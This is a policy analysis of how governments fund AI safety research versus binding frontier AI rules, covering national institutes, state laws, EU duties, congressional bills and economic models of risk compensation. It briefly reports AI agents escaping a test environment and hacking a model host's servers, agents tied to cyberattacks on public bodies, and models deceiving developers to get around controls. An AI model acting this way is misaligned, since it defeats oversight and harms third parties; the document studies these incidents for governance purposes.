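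In February 2026, after a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. Solomon summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa and asked what they would change. The lapsed Act might not have required OpenAI to contact the police either. But the episode showed that a minister could do little beyond calling a meeting, and a research institute could not give a minister the power to do more.

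### Australia

In September 2024 Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and the organisations that use their systems would have had to test AI before release, monitor it afterwards, keep records and allow human oversight. The proposal also covered the most capable general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody can foresee all their uses. It left open whether to amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a separate AI act.

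Ed Husic, the minister responsible, lost his post after the May 2025 election, although the Labor government stayed in office. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had reviewed the gaps in existing law. It worried that new rules would hold back the economic gains from AI.

The government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. Its National AI Plan, released on 2 December, did not adopt the ten guardrails. The plan relies on existing laws, most of which apply regardless of the technology used, and on the regulators that already enforce them. The institute is to monitor and test advanced AI, share its findings, and help identify gaps in the law.

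Of the three countries, Australia comes closest to visibly exchanging regulation for a safety institute, because the new institute and the end of the proposed regulatory guardrails came within eight days of each other. But the official reason for dropping the guardrails was that existing law was mostly sufficient, and they had been further from becoming law than the Canadian bill. Much depends on how the government responds when the institute finds a gap in the law, because no minister or regulator is obliged to fill it.

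Breese reports that by October 2026, AI agents from American frontier developers had been linked to cyberattacks on public bodies in Australia, Canada and the US. Existing law is of limited use here because hacking laws apply after an attack and usually require proof that a person intended it. The guardrails would have required testing beforehand.

### Japan and India

Japan opened an AI Safety Institute inside a government agency for information technology in February 2024. In May 2025 its parliament passed an act to promote AI research and use. Under the act, the government can investigate serious cases, give companies guidance and expect them to cooperate, but there are no penalties, so the act is not a binding rule in the sense used here. Japan had considered firmer duties for the largest developers but chose this lighter form because it wanted companies to invest and thought existing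 laws were adequate for many harms.

India announced its own institute in January 2025, as a network of universities and other research bodies. It belongs to the "safe and trusted AI" part of a national AI programme. That part received about 205 million of the programme's nearly 104 billion rupees, or 0.2%. In guidelines published in November 2025, the government concluded that India does not need a separate AI law for now. It does make binding rules about harms it considers urgent, and in February 2026 it required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video. India fails the counterfactual test because it had no frontier AI bill to drop.

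### The five countries compared

| Country | Research money | Rule dropped or delayed | Main stated reason | The body's power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £80 million a year for the institute; £27 million for the Alignment Project with its partners | Binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, promised in 2024 | Build capability first; later, international principles first and fear of losing access | None; access is voluntary |
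| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed January 2025 | Economic benefits; other countries will not accept constraints | None |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Ten mandatory guardrails, proposed in 2024 | Existing law covers most harms | None; it advises government and regulators |
| Japan | Institute within a government agency | Firmer duties considered; law passed without penalties | Encouraging innovation; existing law | None |
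| India | About 205 million rupees for safe and trusted AI | None proposed | No separate law needed for now | None |

### Other explanations for the missing laws

A change of leadership explains why the Canadian bill lapsed, but it explains little about the other cases. Labour promised a bill before winning power in Britain and then did not introduce one, and the same parties stayed in power in Canada and Australia. Changes of minister probably mattered more. Husic and Champagne had both put their names to detailed proposals, and their successors had not.

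American pressure better explains the timing. Trump returned to office in January 2025, Vance warned foreign governments about regulation in February, and the reported delay to the British bill came the same month. Canada gave up its digital services tax that June to restart trade talks with the US, which shows how much influence Washington had over a related policy, though the link to AI legislation is less direct. The Australian government, however, gave domestic reasons for not legislating, and the Productivity Commission's advice would have mattered under any American president.

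Fear of losing investment, or the technology itself, appears in some form in nearly every country. All five depend heavily on models from foreign companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most developers of the leading models are outside British jurisdiction, but still recommends legislation. A small market takes a risk by acting alone, so its government could reasonably want others to act at the same time. But agreement among the G20 would need both the US and China, and a government waiting for it would be in the same position if it had never founded a safety institute.

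Unlike these governments, South Korea opened an AI safety institute and also passed a law. The institute opened in November 2024, and a month later parliament passed a general AI law with safety duties for models trained using very large amounts of computing. The law took effect in January 2026 and is binding, although its fines are small and the government delayed their enforcement. South Korea also trades heavily with the US and wants investment in AI, so neither those pressures nor having an institute makes a law impossible.

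The dates also suggest that governments did not simply fund research in exchange for avoiding regulation. Canada funded an institute and an enforcement office in the same package, so it intended the research to accompany regulation, and only the research remained when the regulation failed. Britain founded its institute in November 2023 under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, who had said that he would not rush to regulate and wanted the government to understand the technology first. Labour promised binding rules eight months later, so nobody can have offered the institute in exchange for them. But in February 2026 Narayan made an argument close to Sunak's, so an existing institute can become a reason for a later government to delay a law it has promised.

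### Whether institutes make later laws more likely

An institute might bring legislation closer by giving ministers expert advice that does not come from the companies. Britain offers some evidence of this. The day before Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, the AI Security Institute sent him a letter warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed how uncertain this was. He read parts of the letter to the committee and said that his intervention had come partly from the institute (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The warning therefore changed what he asked of other countries, but it had not yet changed his plans for legislation in Britain.

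The institute's difficulties have also made the case for a law more specific. In 2024 ministers spoke in general terms about requirements on developers. After three years of voluntary testing have shown where companies stop cooperating, the business committee can now name the missing powers. For example, it wants someone to have authority when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

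The government may make a smaller change sooner. It is considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October, so that organisations identify and report near misses involving AI. Narayan said ministers would consult technical experts on the proposals. The bill mainly covers essential services such as energy and health, data centres, and companies that manage other firms' IT. A hospital might have to report that an AI agent had nearly shut down its systems, but the agent's developer would still not have to show anyone its tests.

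## How research findings become enforceable rules

A finding about an AI model binds a developer only after several groups have acted on it. Researchers develop a measurement. A standards body or government agency settles on one version of it, and a legislature or regulator requires developers to use that version. Officials then have to check that developers complied and penalise those that did not. Public research money pays mainly for developing the measurement and sometimes for standardising it.

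### A cyber test, step by step

Suppose a government wants to restrict models that can break into a company's network without human help. A university builds a simulated network, gives a model a starting point and a target, and records whether the model reaches it.

The result depends partly on how many attempts the testers allow. If a model breaks in on one attempt in ten on average, and the attempts are independent, a developer that tries once has a 90% chance of seeing no break-in. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attackers can try again, so a single attempt would understate the danger. The researchers must also decide which tools the model gets, how much computing it can use and whether its safeguards are on.

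The second step is to standardize these choices so that officials can compare one developer's results with another's. NIST, for example, could publish a standard that requires ten attempts with the safeguards off and sets the number of successes at which a model counts as dangerous. Setting that threshold is only partly a scientific question, because it depends on how much risk the public should accept. The process can stop here if experts disagree, if companies on the standards committee hold out for an easier test, or if every new model passes the test before the committee has finished.

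Next, someone has to make the test a legal requirement. A statute could name the test, but legislators would then have to amend the law whenever researchers improved the test. A statute could instead require the "state of the art", as the EU's AI Act does, and leave developers to decide much of what that means. Or it could let a regulator choose and update the test. This seems the best option for a technology that changes so quickly, although US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they adopt it.

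To enforce a rule, a regulator needs access to the model, staff who can repeat the test and the power to act on a bad result. A plan from OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the capacity to finish its evaluations on time.

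In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have kept an advanced AI system off the market until it met safety criteria in a testing programme run by the Energy Department (Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025)). The department would then have used the test data to draft a plan for permanent oversight. The bill's text, reproduced on congress.wiki, calls for standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements "specifically informed by testing and evaluation data". This is the clearest legal link between research and rules in any of the American proposals, but Congress did not pass the bill and would have had to act again to adopt the plan.

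Findings can also reach legislators directly. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, reports that Lori Trahan decided to support a federal AI bill after the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were announced. Incidents have had a similar effect. Members of the House of Representatives founded an AI safety caucus in November 2026, citing OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment in July and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). The caucus had 26 members, seven of them Republicans. Such evidence can persuade politicians that a law is necessary, but it doesn't supply the test that the law would use.

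### California's veto, report and law

California came close to enacting a strict frontier AI law in 2024, when both houses of its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, an annual independent audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

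Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that California might need its own law, but wrote that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also mentioned that the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was developing guidance on national security risks.

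SB 1047 fits the idea of research in place of a rule better than any other case. It meets the counterfactual test because it lacked only the governor's signature, and the veto message at least partly meets the stated-reason test. Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, to advise on workable safeguards, but he did not offer a research fund.

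The group published its final report in June 2025. For it, the group reviewed existing evidence rather than running new experiments on models, and drew on the history of industries such as tobacco, where companies knew about harms long before the public did. The report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, third-party assessments and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse any particular bill. These recommendations addressed the problem that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and the state could act on most of them without waiting for a better test.

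Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report more closely. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report them. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

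SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its shutdown requirement, and its audits. Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, so a company can comply by following lenient ones, though it must publish the framework that contains them.

California's SB 53 lets research influence the law in two narrow ways. A large developer's framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards. If NIST published a standard cyber test, the developer would have to address it, but could explain that it preferred its own. From 2027, the state's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions need updating.

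SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe and equitable AI research, which SB 1047 had included too. A consortium would first design it. But SB 53 provided no money, and the section on CalCompute was to take effect only once the legislature appropriated some. In California, then, the binding duties came before the support for research.

### New York and Illinois

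New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to SB 53. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large developers ahead of 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

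Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The extra year is useful because few organisations have experience of auditing frontier developers. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests its framework promised, who saw the results and whether anybody overruled them. It is much harder to establish whether those tests could have detected a dangerous model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that claims about AI safety still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. Illinois's law creates demand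 for audits, and public money for such a body would improve the supply.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories testing different kinds of AI law. The comparison is good, but the three state laws are similar and will produce evidence mainly about disclosure and reporting. None tests what happens when a state forbids the release of a model, because Newsom vetoed one bill that would have done so and Hochul had the provision removed from another.

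### The European Union

The EU adopted the AI Act, which is broader than any American state's AI law, and then had to work out what parts of it meant. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Counting operations requires no theory of safety, so the EU could decide which models to cover before it knew how best to test them.

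Much of the detail comes from a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

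A signatory must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception allows for a shortage of evaluators, which public research funding could help fix.

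Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Until a formal European standard replaces the code, a company can follow it to show that it meets its legal duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies.

The Commission could not fine these companies during the first year, and its power to do so under the Act begins on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than California's $1 million. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market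 in August 2025 into compliance.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying another part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but they depended on technical standards that did not yet exist because the committees writing them had fallen behind. The proposal would delay the start to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, because frontier developers had a workable code of practice.

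### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other members from both parties introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

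Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Its sponsors call it a "floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

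| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Verification organisations that the government licenses and developers hire |
| Who sets the standard | The government | A new regulator sets up the system of evaluations | The regulator sets minimum requirements for frameworks; verifiers propose their own benchmarks |
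| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The government, whose approval is needed before release | The commerce secretary, by temporary order |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill. It would require models to be tested before a company uses them internally, as well as before public release. It would also make developers liable for some unintended harm their models do to third parties. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they use to develop them.

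CAISI could enforce a limit on computing by counting chips and operations, but to enforce a limit on capabilities it would need a measure that stayed reliable from one generation of models to the next. SAFE would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of development. That requirement would need an enforceable definition, something Lorica found missing from proposals to ban recursive self-improvement.

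The FRONTIER Act relies more on private expertise. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation with access to their unredacted records at any time. These developers are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

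The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. No federal official could use any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not have used export controls for that purpose. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

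The July bill (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)) also includes provisions to keep the tests up to date. Anyone applying for a verifier's licence must say which benchmarks and methods it will use and how it will keep them in step with the technology. The regulator must revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier reported the fault and the developer failed to fix it. The risk of losing the licence gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, even though the developers are their customers.

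The July text is less flexible about which models it covers. The bill lets the regulator raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it, even though the bill tells the regulator to account for efficiency gains. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds.

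The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. This favours SAFE's approach, provided that CAISI gets many more staff, since it could hardly place evaluators in every company on $10 million a year.

In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. SAFE comes closest to meeting the request for standards. FRONTIER would require annual audits, but according to Hashim and colleagues it contains no binding federal safety standards.

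None of these duties would start soon. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the regulator would have 180 days to write the main rules, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues regard as the bill's biggest problem. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills when Democrats take control of Congress that month, but the president could still veto them.

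The July version of FRONTIER contains no research funding. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not mention any when they presented SAFE, and Hashim and colleagues mention none in their comparison of the three bills. Yet all three depend on evaluations good enough to justify stopping a product worth billions of dollars. FRONTIER would leave verifiers to develop their own methods, presumably with the fees developers pay them. Better public research would make the bills easier to enforce, but Congress would have to fund it separately.

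### Duties that can start now and duties that need better tests

Protecting whistleblowers requires no progress in AI research. A court can decide whether an AI company fired an engineer for reporting a danger, as it would for an aircraft factory or a hospital. Officials can also easily check whether a developer has registered and published its safety framework.

Incident reporting rules mostly need a clear definition of an incident, but legislators have found it hard to agree on one. The federal draft of June 2026 differed from the California and New York laws on this point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft did not require an incident to have caused actual harm, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A month later, the FRONTIER Act included such deception if it happened outside a test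 designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Developers can report only the incidents they notice. Deception by a model is harder to notice than a stolen model or a hacked server, because successful deception leaves little evidence. Interpretability research could help developers detect it. The reporting duty can start before that research succeeds, but some of the most worrying cases will go unreported until then.

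Rules that decide whether a developer may release a model depend most heavily on better science. FRONTIER would have verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood of each. Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion if the chance of that is one in 1,000, but $10 million if it is one in 100,000. A model expected to bring $100 million in benefits would fail in the first case and pass in the second, and no existing test can reliably determine which case applies.

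Regulators could still block some models under a rule like this. They do not need a precise probability if a model has already escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. But a government that can act only on such clear evidence will often act after the first serious incident.

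## How safety research changes developers' incentives when no rule binds them

No American law yet requires a frontier developer to adopt a safer method when researchers find one. The developer will usually adopt it only if the benefits to the company outweigh the costs. Public research can change some of those costs and benefits. Economists have modelled how this might work for AI and have studied the same question in climate policy, where they have much better data.

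### Why companies pay for too little safety research

A company that funds research pays the whole cost but often gets only part of the benefit, because rivals can read the results or copy the product. Economists call the benefit to others a spillover. Suppose a project on detecting deception in models costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. The project is worth $20 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. A government grant would solve this problem if the researchers published their results.

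Popp's *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (2006) gives typical estimates for research in general, in which additional research earns society a return of 30 to 50% but earns the company doing it only 7 to 15%. Companies decide by their own return, so they turn down many projects that would benefit society.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI safety research is especially likely to suffer from this problem because ideas spread more easily than equipment, and exploratory work costs a lot before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Companies do refine established methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. But some experts think safe AI will require entirely new designs, perhaps with mathematically verifiable guarantees. Trout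 considers public grants essential for this kind of exploratory work.

Markets reward some safety work without government help. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, so a developer that solved this would gain an advantage over its rivals. But Trout argues that developers cannot count on winning customers by reducing catastrophic risks, because those risks are rare and uncertain. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. It later disbanded the team that worked on this.

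Recent figures on spending are scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one from Anthropic, where about 6% of the computing power used for research went to safety in one week of 2026.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. For the US, this would be roughly $300 billion a year, while CAISI receives $10 million. Jones's figure covers any measure that reduces the risk, not only research, and depends on how well the measures work.

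### Why a developer may leave a safer method unused

Suppose a grant pays for a new safeguard that would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year but would also slow the model down and cost the developer $100 million in sales. If the developer would bear only $50 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would make more money by leaving the safeguard out.

Further research could change this decision by making the safeguard cheaper. If it reduced the lost sales to $40 million, the developer would adopt the safeguard without a rule. Research that lowers the cost of safety is therefore likely to influence an unregulated developer more directly than research that only measures the danger, although alarming findings may still affect customers and legislators.

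Companies adopted RLHF voluntarily because it also made their models more useful. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 made the model less convenient for programmers. Anthropic accepted this drawback while export controls were in force, and those controls gave it a much stronger reason to do so than research alone would have.

### How safer technology can lead to faster development

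Developers who adopt a safer method may respond by working faster or releasing more capable models, which economists call risk compensation. The risk may therefore fall by less than researchers expect.

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. Let the risk of a catastrophe equal the hazard per unit of speed multiplied by the speed of development:

risk = hazard × speed

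The developer starts at speed 1 with a hazard of 0.10, so the risk is 10%. Safety research then cuts the hazard to 0.06, and the risk depends on how the developer responds.

| Speed after the research | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 1.3 | 7.8% |
| 1.67 | 10% |
| 2 | 12% |

The risk is the same as before the research when 0.06 × speed = 0.10, which gives a break-even speed of about 1.67. The public is safer than before if a developer speeds up by less than two-thirds, and in greater danger if it speeds up by more.

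A speed limit of 1 would hold the risk at 6%. Without the research, the same limit would have left the risk at 10%, because the developer was already at speed 1. In this example the research and the rule are complements, because the research makes each unit of speed safer and the rule stops the developer from using that improvement to go faster.

The example does not explain why a developer would speed up. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on an online effective altruism forum, gives an explanation that applies even to a developer with no rivals. The developer wants a more capable AI system but could lose everything in a catastrophe. Safety work lets it gain more capability at the same risk, so it chooses more capability.

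A simple version of the model shows how strong this effect can be. Let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability the developer chooses, and suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). Avoiding one is worth C + 1 to the developer, where the 1 is the value of carrying on without AI. The developer's best choice is then C = S − 1. With S = 2, it chooses C = 1 and has a 61% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If outside researchers double the safety work to S = 4, it chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to 47%. If a rule had kept capability at 1, the additional safety work would have raised the chance to 78%.

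This result depends on the developer always gaining from more capability. The post compares AI with aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Frontier developers probably have much more to gain from building more capable systems, although the post takes no position on whether the effect is large for AI.

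### What competition adds

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled risk compensation among competing companies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their model through a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

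In the model, each company chooses between safety and performance. A safety discovery makes any given level of performance safer, but it also lets a company seek higher performance to beat its rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

How much of the benefit remains depends on how careful the companies already were. A company that ignores safety is already close to the highest performance it can afford, so it has little room to take more risk. A safety improvement therefore reduces the total risk. A more careful company has been limiting performance for the sake of safety, and a small improvement may lead it to limit performance less. For such a company, only the largest improvements are sure to make AI safer overall.

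Total risk can rise above its original level in this model, as it does at speed 2 in the worked example. But a partial offset is more plausible, because such a rise requires restrictive assumptions and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of the offset in a model of three competing developers. The developers start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75% as the upper end of a range. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though not for the same scenario.

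In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across several larger improvements, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so most of the benefit remains even without a rule.

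The reasons for racing also survive. Gan calculates how much safety a developer must gain before it accepts one more month of delay. The formula for this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a developer's chance of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If the three developers decided together, it would be only 0.25%, because none could gain by overtaking the others and they would count all the danger they create. Safety research does not change any term in the formula.

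Gan also considers what would happen if every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The risk would be 53.6% if they kept racing and 4.1% if a common rule set their speed. The 4.1% figure has limited practical use because hardly any government would impose such an extreme rule. At the original 5% safety share, the rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power and stretch the 18 months to 69 months. A common rule that delayed development by at most 12 months would reduce the risk from 75% to 47%.

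If only one of the three developers adopts the very slow pace and its rivals respond as they like, the risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three adopt it. This gives reason to doubt that one company's voluntary promise can replace a rule. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the September 2026 White House accord, which does not limit speed.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can either race or keep their capabilities in step with progress in safety. According to Gan's summary of one result, a low risk of disaster can sustain a permanent race, while a high risk rules it out. Research that makes racing less dangerous could therefore make it more attractive.

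Governments may also give developers resources directly, such as free computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which extra resources always bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With fewer firms, extra resources may leave each one with more to spend on safety (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*). As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to support common rules, which would let them slow down without losing to a rival.

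### What a rule changes in the models

Gan's paper on the allocation of computing power studies one developer under a regulator. At first the developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The regulator moves some of the customers' share to safety research, but customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

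This reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The developer does much of the additional safety work early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. But the returns diminish, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

These figures do not show what research funding alone would achieve. Gan assumes the regulator can see how the developer uses its computing power and can enforce the allocation, and that the developer has no interests of its own. A government could instead pay for additional safety computing, but then nothing would hold capability research at 50%. Enforcement would also be difficult in practice, because safety research is hard to tell from capability research and some projects advance both.

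A rule that slows development also gives researchers more time. The forum post *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* offers a rough rule of thumb that doubling the available time doubles progress in alignment, while doubling the number of trained researchers multiplies it by only about 1.4. If a delay doubled both, progress would be 2.8 times as great. Governments and donors would have to spend eight times as much to achieve the same through funding alone. The post offers no data for this rule of thumb, but some research plausibly depends on earlier results and cannot go much faster with more people.

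A rule can also make matters worse if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyze a case in which a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Both can invest in safety, and the developer chooses first. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

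The table shows their simplest case, with revenue split equally. A safety floor is the minimum level of safety a company must reach. The units are arbitrary.

| Rule | Safety when the developer finishes | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

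If a weak safety floor applies only to the specialist, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. Floors for both companies double the product's safety and leave both better off. The companies could not have reached this result through a promise, because the specialist would have gained by investing less once the developer had invested.

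A hospital supplier that must meet a weak safety standard may end up doing safety work that the AI developer would otherwise have done. This is a problem for the British government's argument that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak standard for the supplier will lower overall safety. But their model treats safety as a single number, and real sector rules may be strong enough to avoid the effect.

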